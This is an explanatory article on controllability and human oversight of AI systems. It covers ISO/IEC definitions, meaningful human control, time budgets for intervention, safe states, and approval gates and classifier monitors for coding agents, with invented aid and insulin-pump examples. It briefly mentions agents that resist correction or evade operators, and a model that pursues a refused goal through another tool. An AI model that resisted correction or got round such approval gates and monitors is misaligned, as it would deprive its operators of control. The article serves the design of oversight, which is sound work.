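# Controllability in Trustworthy AI: Human Oversight of Data, Training and Testing

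## What controllability means in AI

Controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a person, or another agent outside the system, intervene in how it works. A system is controllable if its operator can not only see what it is doing but also correct its outputs, take a decision away from it or switch it off. Engineers, standards bodies and regulators treat controllability as one ingredient of trustworthy AI, the effort to make AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. It matters most where a system's outputs affect someone's health, money or legal position and nobody can fully predict those outputs. Machine learning outputs are usually this hard to predict because the model derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by developers.

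The standard definition of controllability comes from ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2022) published jointly. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of the committee responsible for AI standards, reproduces the definition, under which controllability allows "a human or another external agent to intervene in the system's functioning". ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification usually cited as TS 8200, adopts this definition and builds a detailed framework on it. Under TS 8200, a controllable system must both represent its own state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

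In TS 8200, ISO/IEC uses the words "or another external agent" to deliberately leave open who or what does the controlling. It even describes a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control. Suppose a monitoring program halts a trading algorithm whenever losses pass a limit. The algorithm is controllable, even if no person looks at it for months. A system can therefore be controllable without human oversight, in which people monitor the system, judge what it does and can intervene. ISO/IEC calls controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight.

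Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to assign people, train them and give them a place in its structure. They measure its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so an overseer's presence alone does not make it effective. In the worst case, they warn, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, while everyone else believes that someone is in control.

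### An example: deciding on aid applications

An invented example illustrates these distinctions here and in later sections. A city receives 40,000 applications for financial aid a year, or 160 on each of 250 working days. A model proposes "grant" or "refuse" for each application, and four human reviewers see the proposals and make the decisions. The developers trained the model on 50,000 of the city's past decisions, each consisting of an application and an official's answer. That answer is the label, the part of a training example from which the model learns what to propose.

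The model is controllable in a minimal sense if reviewers can override its proposals with their own decisions and somebody can switch it off while the city continues to decide by hand. Deciding by hand is then the safe state, a condition in which the stopped system causes no further harm, provided that applications do not pile up unanswered. The city could make the system more controllable without adding human overseers by installing a small program that suspends the model whenever a day's refusals rise far above the usual number. Whether the reviewers exercise oversight depends on their time, their knowledge and their standing to disagree with the model, and nobody can determine these by inspecting the software.

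### What controllability is not

Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, had an exact definition of controllability long before AI standards did. Rudolf Kálmán gave it its modern form around 1960. In a linear system, the state is a list of *n* numbers *x* that changes over time according to d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the input an operator chooses and the matrices *A* and *B* describe how the state and the input affect the rate of change. The system is controllable if some input can drive it from any starting state to any target state in finite time. This is true exactly when the matrix [*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B*] has rank *n*, which means roughly that the input affects every independent direction in which the state can vary. For example, if there are two draining water tanks and a single tap that fills only the left one, the rank is 1 and the operator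 cannot control the level in the right tank. Adding a pipe from the left tank to the right raises the rank to 2, which makes the system controllable.

The ISO/IEC sense is looser than the control-theory sense in one respect, because the city needs to be able to correct and stop its model, not put it into any internal state. It is more demanding in another, because TS 8200 includes the ability to infer a system's state from its outputs, which control theorists treat as a separate property, observability. Car engineers use "controllability" for a rating of hazards that assumes the vehicle has a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that in ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, controllability is the chance that a driver's timely reaction will avert a particular harm, graded in four classes from C0 to C3.

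Within AI, people most often confuse controllability with explainability and robustness. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 defines explainability as the property of expressing the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. In practice, a system can have one of these three properties without the others. If the city's model gave clear reasons for every refusal, but the refusals were mailed before anyone could stop them, the model would be explainable but not controllable. A model with a working override is controllable even if nobody can understand its reasoning. A robust model may need fewer interventions, but robustness does not make intervention possible. *Position* (2026) makes this last point about safety in general, arguing that a system can be helpful, harmless and robust on many benchmarks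 and still escape meaningful authority once it has started on an unsafe course of action. Its remedy includes interruption that halts execution, since a model that states a refusal may still pursue the same end through another tool or by delegating the task.

Corrigibility is harder to separate from controllability. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term to AI safety in a 2015 paper, to describe an agent that cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down even when its goals give it a reason to resist. Corrigibility is a disposition of the system, whereas controllability also includes the channels, permissions and switches around it. Even a perfectly corrigible agent is not controllable if it has no working connection to its operators. Operators may also be able to stop an agent that wants to evade them but lacks the ability. This control is worth having, but it lasts only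 until the agent can get past the barriers. The question of whether a system would resist correction hardly arises for the aid model, which only sorts applications, but it is central for an agent that can write code and use credentials.

### Its place among the principles of trustworthy AI

Some sets of AI principles list controllability separately. Japan's 2017 draft guidelines for AI research and development do this, China's 2021 ethical norms pair it with trustworthiness, and Amazon Web Services includes it as a dimension of responsible AI. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) applies its principle of "human controllability" to the whole life of a system, from override options in the design to audit trails and regulatory supervision.

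In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published ethics guidelines with seven requirements, which ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarises. The guidelines cover controllability under "human agency and oversight" rather than as a separate requirement. The other requirements include technical robustness, transparency and accountability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2023 list of characteristics has no heading for control or oversight. In *Controllable AI*, Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023) compare the two lists and prefer the American one, partly because human oversight can be a problem in heavily automated settings such as industrial production.

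A team that starts from the ISO/IEC definition may build an excellent stop function but never appoint anyone to use it, while a team that starts from the European heading may appoint a reviewer but never find out whether the stop function works. Both teams may overlook human agency, which Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, take to be the broad idea that people should be in control of the important parts of their own lives, with oversight as one means to it. For example, the city's reviewers could have complete control of the model while applicants had no way to question a refusal. Even on the narrower topic of control, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) finds that existing descriptions of controllability do too little to guide the design of the interaction between people and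 AI. It adds the reasonable constraint that users should not have to watch a system in detail and intervene repeatedly, since automation was meant to spare them that work.

### Control in place of explanation

Kieseberg and colleagues propose "controllable AI" as an alternative to trustworthy AI, starting from the assumption that no AI system deserves trust. They argue that developers will not give up powerful models for weaker but explainable ones, because companies and states are competing, and that in some cases they should not. In their view, an explanation is not worth losing ten percentage points of accuracy in cancer detection. We do not require such explanations from people either; a driver who overlooked another car often cannot say why. In a shorter statement of the idea, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger require controls that detect when a system strays too far from its target behaviour,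 and ways to recalibrate it or shut it down when it does.

The tools they suggest are mostly familiar from engineering. Sanity checks reject results outside known bounds, such as a finding of testicular cancer in a biological woman. When nobody can specify those bounds, a second, simpler model trained on different data can supply them. Fixed rules, which they call "divine rules", overrule the model in predefined cases, and fail-safes reset it or shut it down when triggered. They also allow for deliberate backdoors that let an operator disable a system that no longer responds, though they concede that most security researchers would call a backdoor a weakness.

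This is a sound design attitude, and it suits large models, whose workings developers still only partly understand. But it depends more on detecting errors than Kieseberg and colleagues admit. A sanity check would catch the aid model if it proposed a grant to someone far above the income limit, but would miss a wrongful refusal in an ordinary, borderline case, because it looks just like a rightful one. To find it, a reviewer needs either the correct answer or some account of how the model reached its own. Kieseberg and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they demote explainability from a requirement to a method but rate it one of the most powerful methods for noticing a loss of control. Their paper is an editorial meant to open a discussion. It reports no experiments, and they ask for case studies.

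The comparison with human decision-makers is also incomplete. Kieseberg and colleagues observe that when a person makes a bad decision and cannot explain it, we want either a correction or consequences for the person at fault. A model cannot bear consequences, so someone else must. A separate, philosophical literature on meaningful human control starts from the question of who that should be.

That phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapon systems, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on the subject. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a theoretical basis. They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an act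 if the mechanism that produced it is their own and responds to reasons. Applied to machines, this account gives two conditions. First, the system must track human reasons, meaning that its behaviour must change when the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it change. Second, its acts must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

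Being able to intervene in a system does not by itself satisfy either condition. Suppose the city council votes that child benefit no longer counts as income. If the model still proposes refusals under the old rule, it fails to track the council's reasons, even if reviewers can easily override each refusal. Or suppose the developers expected the reviewers to catch mistakes, while the reviewers assumed the developers had removed them. A person then signs every refusal, but none traces back to anyone in the required sense. On this account, people can also remain responsible for a system without constantly operating it by hand. The account has a practical weakness. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no generally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised the notion as subjective and ambiguous. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful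 human control*, set out to turn the notion into properties that developers can act on.

### Who intervenes, and at what point

Different people might exercise control at different stages of an AI system's life. Kowald and colleagues divide that life into design (settling requirements, understanding the problem, planning the data), development (building, documenting and evaluating the model) and deployment (putting the system into use, then monitoring and updating it). ISO/IEC 22989 divides it more finely, from inception to retirement, and includes a separate stage for verification and validation between development and deployment. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it serves its intended use in real conditions. A system built to the wrong specification can pass verification but fail validation.

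Two organisations usually share the work. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the EU AI Act's names for them, provider and deployer. The provider builds or commissions the system, then supplies it to others or brings it into use itself. The deployer uses it under its own authority. If the city buys its model from a software company, the company is the provider and the city is the deployer, but if the city's own staff build it, the city is both. In Baum and Laux's account, the provider answers for the system's design and updates over a longer period that includes the deployer's whole cycle of setting up, using and inspecting it.

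For control during use, the 2019 European guidelines name three modes:

| Mode | What people do | In the aid example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Take part in each decision | Reviewers decide every application |
| Human on the loop | Monitor the running system and step in when needed | Letters go out automatically unless a reviewer stops them |
| Human in command | Decide whether, when and how to use the system at all | The council sets the model's remit or withdraws it |

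Baum and Laux think the spatial metaphor hides what matters, so they replace it with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the system can't produce a decision without their contribution, and on the loop if the system produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. They call the first a gate and the second a switch. The test separates cases that sound alike: a computer that acts once a person approves has a gate, while one that gives the person a short time to object before it acts has a switch. The four reviewers are a gate by this test.

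A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every proposal without judging it is in the loop but provides no oversight, and a prepared observer with a working switch may protect applicants better. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight is by nature a corrective role, exercised from outside the decision process, whereas the European guidelines treat being in the loop as a form of oversight. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters for the city's reviewers, who both make the decisions and check the model that shapes them. People are poor judges of a process they are running, so Baum and Laux propose adding a layer of oversight that does not depend on the reviewers. Gaube and colleagues describe two such layers in addition to real-time oversight of single outputs. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and can lead to retraining, while compliance oversight enforces legal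 and contractual duties. An analyst who compared refusal rates across districts every month would be doing systemic oversight, and could see patterns that no reviewer sees in a single file.

### Controlling how a system is made

As the table presents them, all three modes concern a system in use. People can also control how a system is made by deciding which data go into it, who labels them and by what rule, when to halt training or return to an earlier version, and which test results are good enough for release. Developers thereby shape how the system tends to behave, which affects all 40,000 of the year's proposals, whereas a reviewer of the system in use acts on a proposal about one applicant.

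Control over how a system is built largely determines whether people can control it in use. A reviewer can use only the controls that developers built and judge only from the information they chose to display. The data matter at least as much. Kieseberg and colleagues describe machine-learning systems as "data defined software", in which the dangers often lie in the model and what it learned, even though the code may be faultless. Suppose that city officials in past years wrongly refused people with irregular earnings. Those refusals are now labels among the 50,000 training examples, and the model reproduces them. A tester who scores the model against the same records will find it accurate. A reviewer who learned the job in the same office will see a familiar kind of refusal and let it stand. An audit of the labels for that group could have caught the pattern before training. European law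 also addresses oversight at the design stage. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the AI Act obliges those who design high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. This duty will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

Controllability also depends on how the system is used. A provider can deliver a model with every possible control, but those controls will be useless if the city gives its reviewers no time to disagree. Circumstances also change after training. If the council raises the income limit next spring, many of the old labels will become wrong, however carefully they were checked, and the people using the system will have to notice.

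## Deciding what people must be able to control

Before gathering any data, a team should decide what people must be able to control, because later choices depend on it. If the city wants reviewers to double-check refusals of people with irregular earnings, somebody has to record how applicants earn their money, which is hard to add to 50,000 old files. ISO/IEC TS 8200 offers a framework for this decision. Clauses 5 and 6 set out the concepts, from a system's states to the cost of handing over control. Clause 7 covers requirements and levels of controllability, and clause 8 covers the stages of a project, beginning with inception, when the system is only an idea.

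### Harmful scenarios and system states

The first step is to list the harms that control should prevent. Each entry should be specific enough for the team to work out how soon the harm would occur and whether anyone could repair it. "The model is inaccurate" is too vague. A more useful entry is "The model proposes refusing a mother whose income varies from month to month, the reviewer agrees, and she falls behind on her rent." The list should also include foreseeable misuse, such as reviewers accepting every proposal on a busy Friday. Article 14 of the EU AI Act extends human oversight to such misuse, as Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), explains in a guide for companies. The draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, seems to take a similar approach. Its contents list, published in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) by the German standards institute DIN, shows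 that the part on risk management begins with risk scenarios and then covers the reaction timeframe.

Next, the team describes the system's states, or the stages of its operation. The aid model might be running, suspended, in the middle of an update, or running under an income rule that the council has since replaced. ISO/IEC recommends that each state be meaningful to the organisation's work, last long enough for people to test it, be observable to qualified staff, and be reachable through defined operations. The last recommendation is easy to neglect, but if staff cannot deliberately suspend the system, they won't find out whether the suspended state works until there is an emergency.

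A system can be unsafe even when it works as specified, and a failure does not always make it unsafe. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit-scoring system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will default. The system has failed, but ISO/IEC does not count this as an unsafe state. Applying the same reasoning to the aid model would be too lenient, because a safe state must not cause further harm, and a wrongful refusal harms a family that needs the money for rent. The blocked loan counts as safe only if the applicant's loss is ignored. A team therefore has to write down whose losses it will count before it can classify the system's states as safe or unsafe.

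No such list will be complete. ISO/IEC acknowledges that nobody can determine all the outputs of a deep-learning model in advance, so there can always be states that nobody has identified. It also classes uncertain states as unsafe, which the team can use as a default. For example, if the daily count of refusals fails to arrive, the city should hold the day's letters until someone knows why, instead of assuming that nothing is wrong.

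The requirements should also name a sign by which someone can recognise each state. A controller, ISO/IEC's term for the authorised person or other agent who exercises control, can query the system for values, receive signals from it or watch its physical behaviour. The aid model has no physical behaviour to watch, and a proposal made under last year's income rule looks like any other. The reviewers can spot it only if each proposal displays the version of the rule it used. The developers have to know this before they design the records.

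### Control points and the people who hold them

A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply control, such as a function, a switch or a component that receives signals. Developers can build control points specifically for control or use functions that exist for other reasons. For example, the city's mailroom can hold back a batch of letters even if the model has no stop function. ISO/IEC calls a set of control points that serve one purpose a "span of control". It considers control effective if the controller uses the right span, the control works as intended, and the side effects are acceptable.

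For the aid model, the first few lines of the requirements might look like this (all details are invented):

| Harmful scenario | Observable sign | Control point | Who holds it | Time before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model proposes refusing an eligible applicant | Proposal shown beside the full file | Decision field on the review screen | Reviewer | One working day, until the letter leaves |
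| Refusals jump after a software update | Daily refusal count | Switch that suspends the model | Head of the aid office | One working day |
| The model applies an income rule that the council has replaced | Rule version on each proposal | Setting that selects the model version | Head of the aid office, with the developers | Until the new rule takes effect |
| A fault mails letters that nobody has reviewed | Letters without a reviewer's name | Hold on outgoing mail | Duty officer in the mailroom | A few hours |

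The fourth column depends partly on how much power each person should have. A reviewer who could suspend the whole model might do so by mistake, while a head of office who had to approve every correction would delay the work. It also depends on how duties are divided between provider and deployer. Under Article 14, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to carry out. A limit on an insulin pump's dose belongs in the product, because a clinic could hardly add it later. The city can itself require a second reviewer to look at every refusal of a disabled applicant.

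Control often has to pass from the model to a person, from one person to another, or back to the model. ISO/IEC calls it disengagement when one controller releases a set of control points, and engagement when another takes over that set. The handover does not itself correct anything, so a supervisor who has just taken over a suspended model still has 160 applications to deal with. If the old controller releases control too early, nobody is in charge for a while, and if the new one takes over too early, the system may receive contradictory instructions. ISO/IEC allows for a confirmation as part of engagement, and the city would do well to require one, so that the head of office remains responsible for the switch until a named deputy has accepted it.

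Using control and transferring it each have a cost, so ISO/IEC treats the two under separate headings. Suppose the four reviewers can decide only 100 applications a day without the model's proposals. The cost of control is then the 60 applications left undecided each day the model is suspended, or 300 over a five-day week. The cost of transfer is smaller and easier to overlook. It includes the time a supervisor needs to find the switch, read the day's figures and tell the reviewers to start deciding by hand. People will hesitate to intervene if either cost is high, so a team that wants early intervention should keep both low.

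A transfer of control can fail on the person's side or the system's. The person may be absent, distracted or mistaken about the state of the system they are taking over. Carmakers face this problem with partly automated cars, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025) gives guidance on monitoring whether the driver is fit to step in. On the system's side, an instruction may get lost or take effect only in part. ISO/IEC calls a system out of control if it can no longer receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because a connection has broken, resources have run out or an attacker has got in. The requirements should therefore cover loss of contact. If the aid model loses contact with the review screen, it should stop issuing proposals, and no letter should go out based on a proposal that no reviewer saw. The requirements should also cover changes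 that take effect only in part. When a system fails to reach the state its controller wanted, ISO/IEC suggests returning it to its original state, where it can either try again or stay. If the original state was the dangerous one, the team needs a second way to stop the system.

### The time budget

A person can prevent a harm only if noticing the problem, deciding what to do and acting on the decision together take less time than the harm takes to arrive:

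*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

In a hypothetical insulin pump, a model sets a new dose every 5 minutes. Just after one dose, a faulty sensor reading causes the model to set the next one dangerously high. The pump will deliver that dose in 5 minutes, but the wearer needs 7 minutes to intervene: 4 to notice that something is wrong, 2 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the pump. A better stop button could save at most 1 minute, which would not be enough.

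The main safeguard must therefore be a limit built into the pump that blocks any dose above a set size, whatever the model calculates. The pump also needs a second limit, on the total dose over several hours. If the wearer sleeps through the fault for two hours, the pump will deliver 24 doses, each small enough to pass the first limit but perhaps dangerous in total. People still set the limits, answer alarms and review the dosing records, but the wearer's safety in the next five minutes no longer depends on someone reacting in time.

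Car safety engineers have run into the same difficulty. Shinde and colleagues point out that the driver-based rating in ISO 26262 does not directly fit highly automated cars, because no human helps drive them. They keep the idea of avoiding harm within a fixed time but ask whether the car can do it by itself, a capability they call transferability.

AESIA also uses an insulin pump as an example but appears to reach the opposite conclusion. In its version, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient fills the pump and takes it, which works because the device waits for the doctor. A pump that doses every 5 minutes delivers 288 doses a day, too many for a doctor to validate for even one patient. In *Human agency and oversight*, Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues (2023) accordingly consider a human in the loop unsuitable for highly dynamic systems that need real-time decisions. They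 also advise against merely monitoring a high-risk system from outside, unless automation can achieve more safety than human intervention. The pump with built-in limits fits that exception.

A refused aid application leaves far more time to intervene. If the city holds each letter until the next working day, a supervisor who takes three hours to notice a strange run of refusals, one hour to decide and fifteen minutes to stop the mail will finish with hours to spare. Even after the letter has gone, the city can reverse the refusal and pay what it owes. But a reversal can come too late. Back payments will not return a flat to someone already evicted, and applicants who believe the first letter may never ask for a review. For urgent cases, the city should base the time budget on the date the rent is due, not the deadline for appeals.

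### Choosing the kind of oversight

The table of contents of prEN 18229-3 lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. DIN took comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, so details may change. Taken in their ordinary sense, the categories are still useful for planning.

In retrospective review, people examine outputs after the event. This suits harms that build up slowly or that someone can repair. It is too late to prevent a single overdose but a good way to discover that a pump gives slightly too much insulin every night.

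Alert-triggered intervention suits faster harms, provided that the team can specify the signs of trouble in advance and a person has enough time to act after the alert. It spares people from watching a system that mostly works, but exposes them to false alarms. If the pump's alarm went off wrongly for 2 per cent of doses, the wearer would hear it about six times a day (0.02 × 288 = 5.76), sometimes at night, and would probably learn to silence it without looking. The draft has a heading for overload and conflict, and a team should set a maximum number of alerts per person per shift before it chooses the alert thresholds.

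That leaves continuous monitoring, the most demanding of the three, for harms that someone has to catch quickly but nobody can reduce to a rule. Kopeinik and colleagues note that human involvement throughout a system's life is expensive, and that fatigue, heavy workloads and complacency can impair people's performance. Constant watching also shortens only the time it takes to notice a fault. If the wearer of the pump noticed the fault at once, the remaining 3 minutes would fit into the time budget, but nobody can watch a pump day and night. The draft provides for such cases under a heading on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention.

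The city works by prior approval of every case, which is not named in any of the three categories. AESIA nevertheless recommends it for most high-risk systems, including those for granting aid, because the decisions have serious effects and do not need to be immediate. The two approaches are compatible if we accept Baum and Laux's argument that a person whose approval the system needs is part of the decision process. In that case, the city should keep its reviewers and add measures that also cover their decisions. An alert could flag a sudden rise in refusals, and a retrospective review could re-examine a sample of closed files.

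### What an overseer must be able to do

Monitoring a system is useless if the person doing it cannot act. The draft lists four functions for the person in charge of oversight: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. These correspond to the verbs in Article 14, and each requires something different from the system's design.

| Function | Aid model | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard: decide without using the output | The reviewer decides from the file alone | The wearer switches to manual dosing |
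| Override: replace the output with one's own decision | The reviewer changes "refuse" to "grant" | The wearer enters a different dose, within the limits |
| Reverse: undo an output that has taken effect | The city withdraws the refusal and pays the arrears | Impossible, since nobody can take the insulin back out |
| Safe state transition: stop without causing further harm | Reviewers decide by hand, with enough staff | The pump returns to a fixed background dose and sounds an alarm |

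To disregard an output, people need a way to do the task without it. If the review screen shows the model's proposal but hides half of the application, the reviewer has little choice but to follow the proposal. An override works only if every later step treats the person's decision as final. For example, it fails if a reviewer grants an application, but that night a program reruns the model on all open files and restores the refusal. AESIA requires the system to record both the action it proposed and the one the responsible person took. An auditor could use these records to detect this fault and see how often people disagree with the model.

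Reversal is the hardest function to design because an output can have effects beyond the original decision. A refusal may reach the housing office, cancel a travel discount and count against the applicant next year. To reverse it, the city needs a list of everywhere the decision was sent. ISO/IEC warns that some side effects on a system's surroundings are irreversible, and says this needs particular care in fields such as manufacturing. Where reversal is impossible, as with the pump, the earlier safeguards have to be stronger.

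Choosing the safe state also takes thought, because "off" is not always safe. A person with type 1 diabetes who receives no insulin for many hours can become dangerously ill, so a pump that stopped would replace one danger with another. But a background dose would be wrong for someone whose blood sugar is already low. The pump therefore needs at least two safe states and a reliable way to choose between them, ideally one that does not depend on the failed sensor.

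### Approval rules for AI agents

An AI agent pursues a task over many steps, using tools that may edit files, run programs, browse the web or send messages. The method is the same as for the aid model, but there are far more control points, since someone could allow, block or undo each use of a tool. The most useful distinction is whether operators can undo an action themselves. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which applies this distinction to Anthropic's coding agent, explains that no local control can reverse a push of code to a shared server, a published page or a sent message, so monitoring is not enough and these actions need a control that can block them beforehand.

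| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Read a project file | There is nothing to undo | Log |
| Edit a file whose earlier versions are saved | Yes | Log and undo |
| Delete a file that has no backup | No | Back it up first, or ask for approval |
| Send a message, publish a page, pay a bill | No | Ask for approval |
| Turn off the log or widen the agent's own permissions | Perhaps, but too late | Block |

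Some rows depend on others. An agent that reads a password can later send it to a stranger, so unrestricted reading is acceptable only if the approval gate on sending works and the approver can see the message's contents. Developers can also move an action from one row to another. For example, if they delay outgoing emails by ten minutes, the operator can cancel a message during that time and may no longer need to approve routine ones.

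Asking for approval of everything may not be safer, because people stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Until August 2026, Claude Code came close to asking for approval of everything by default. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Claude Code could generally read files freely but might stop for permission before modifying or moving them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts.

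Most requests probably concern safe commands that deserve approval, so that figure does not prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands is much more informative. Hyrax, a website that summarised Anthropic's results, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. An automated classifier, a separate model that judges whether a command is safe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. People blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If the later commands had simply been harder to recognise, the classifier would probably have got worse too, so fatigue is the likelier explanation.

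People review an agent's work better when they have something worth reading. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits before starting work, against 3 per cent of single requests. Some of these rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they do show that users read the plans. A team can therefore ask for approval rarely, at points where the choice is meaningful. If an agent takes 200 actions in a day and only four reach the outside world, a rule based on reversibility produces four requests instead of 200. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* came to a similar rule on his own. He lets the agent write all his code without approval prompts but goes back to reviewing case by case when the work affects other teams.

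Experienced users seem to be moving the same way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which these users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something looked unusual. In Baum and Laux's terms, they exchange a gate for a switch. This is reasonable for edits they can undo, but stopping the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

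For the actions in between, developers increasingly use a second model as the approver. Claude Code's classifier is one example, and Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes another in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, where a separate reviewer agent gives the final approval. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Code's classifier does much better than a tired human, but it still lets through about one dangerous command in nine, so it is not enough on its own for actions that cannot be undone. An agent without access to the payment system, by contrast, cannot make a wrong payment even if its reviewer fails. Model approval also needs a human fallback. Claude Code, for instance, returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

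The requirements must also settle what the agent does while it waits for an answer. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a technical contract that covers what triggers a request to a human, what the human may decide, how the system behaves in the meantime and what happens if nobody is reachable. It is one person's draft, not an internet standard, but it specifies the right things. If nobody answers a request to approve an irreversible action, the agent should treat that as a refusal. It can continue with work that it can undo and leave the email in the outbox.

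In a later version of the draft, Sato places the enforcement of these rules outside the agent, so that the agent cannot opt out of them. *Position* follows the same principle and divides control of a running agent into six functions: deciding whose instructions take priority, setting the limits of permission, translating those limits into conditions that software can check, monitoring the agent, intervening, and logging what happened. An instruction in the agent's prompt to "ask before sending anything" only sets a limit of permission, and the agent may forget or misread it. A mail server that refuses unapproved messages would still block them if that happened. Who administers the barrier also matters. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that an organisation's central policy for the agent overrides a user's wishes only on a device that the user does not administer.

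### Common design failures

Many failures of control can be spotted in the plans, before anything is built. For example, a system may have a stop button but no safe state to enter when someone presses it. The city might buy a model with a working off switch and then reassign the staff who know how to decide applications by hand. Nobody would then dare to use the switch, because applicants would be left without an answer. AESIA asks for both a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a business continuity plan, which deserve equal attention.

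Stopping the model may not stop actions it has already started. Letters in the print queue will still go out, and an agent may have scheduled a task for the night or handed one to another agent. The team should trace each output from the model to the outside world and put a control point after the last place where it can be queued or delayed. The stop command should not use the same network or server as the system's ordinary work, because the fault that makes a stop necessary can also block the command.

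An overseer's lack of authority is harder to spot in a diagram. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a civil servant who once assessed a family's finances by talking with them at home and now, like the family, has to rely on an online form. When a situation is too complex for the form, the assessor needs the freedom to depart from it. In the city's case, the assessor needs a "grant" button that works even if the income entered points to a refusal, and a manager who does not count each use of the button as an error. If reviewers have to justify every disagreement with the model but are never asked to justify agreeing, they will soon agree more often.

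Too much human control can also be a fault. Kopeinik and colleagues mention heavy machinery that lets its users disconnect the safety devices. If the wearer of the insulin pump could switch off the dose limit with one tap, a confused or sleepy person could remove the only safeguard that works within five minutes. The wearer should be able to lower the limit at any time, but only the doctor should be able to raise it.

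## Human oversight of data collection, labelling and filtering

Once a team has written its control requirements, it can start assembling data. Several decisions then need a named owner: which sources to admit, what to leave out, what each label means, who settles disagreements and who approves the finished dataset. Otherwise, someone will make these decisions without meaning to. For example, an engineer who drops every file with an empty income field to stop a program from crashing may remove most of the city's self-employed applicants.

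In the aid example, the owners might be as follows (all details are invented):

| Decision | Owner | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Which sources to admit | Head of the aid office | Origin, dates and legal basis of each source |
| What to exclude | Head of the aid office, with the data protection officer | Each exclusion rule and the number of files it removed |
| What "eligible" means | Benefits lawyer | Numbered versions of the label rules |
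| How to settle a disputed label | Senior official who labelled none of the files | The answer and the reason for it |
| Whether the dataset is fit for training | Official outside the development team | Signed approval of one exact version |

*Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2024) treats choices about collecting and labelling data as part of human agency and oversight, because bias in these choices can limit the autonomy of the people it affects.

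### Admitting and excluding data

The owner of a source should know who produced the data, for what purpose and under which rules. Suppose the city's 50,000 decisions cover eight years, and the council raised the income limit in the fifth. Many of the earlier refusals would be wrong today. The head of the aid office can leave those files out, which shrinks the dataset, or pay someone to decide them again under the current limit. Either option is better than leaving them in because nobody noticed that the limit had changed.

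Data collected for another purpose often contain things that nobody would have chosen to include. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document-sorting models. The pages come from an archive of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. When they replaced such details with invented ones on 445 résumés, none of a classifier's predictions changed. The city could probably do the same with names and telephone numbers, which do not affect eligibility.

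Other material must be removed because it reveals the correct label. Most RVL-CDIP pages carry an identification code from the lawsuits. A classifier given only features of these codes sorted the pages into 16 categories with 69 per cent accuracy. An aid file might contain a form number that clerks add only after a refusal. A model trained on such files would learn to rely on the number, then fail on new applications, which do not have one yet. Someone who knows the office's paperwork should check that the information in every field existed before the official decided.

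The team should also set the test files aside at this stage. In RVL-CDIP, 35.2 per cent of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model can score well partly by memorising training pages. Families may apply for aid every year, so the city should keep all of a household's files in either the training data or the test data.

### Defining labels and settling disagreements

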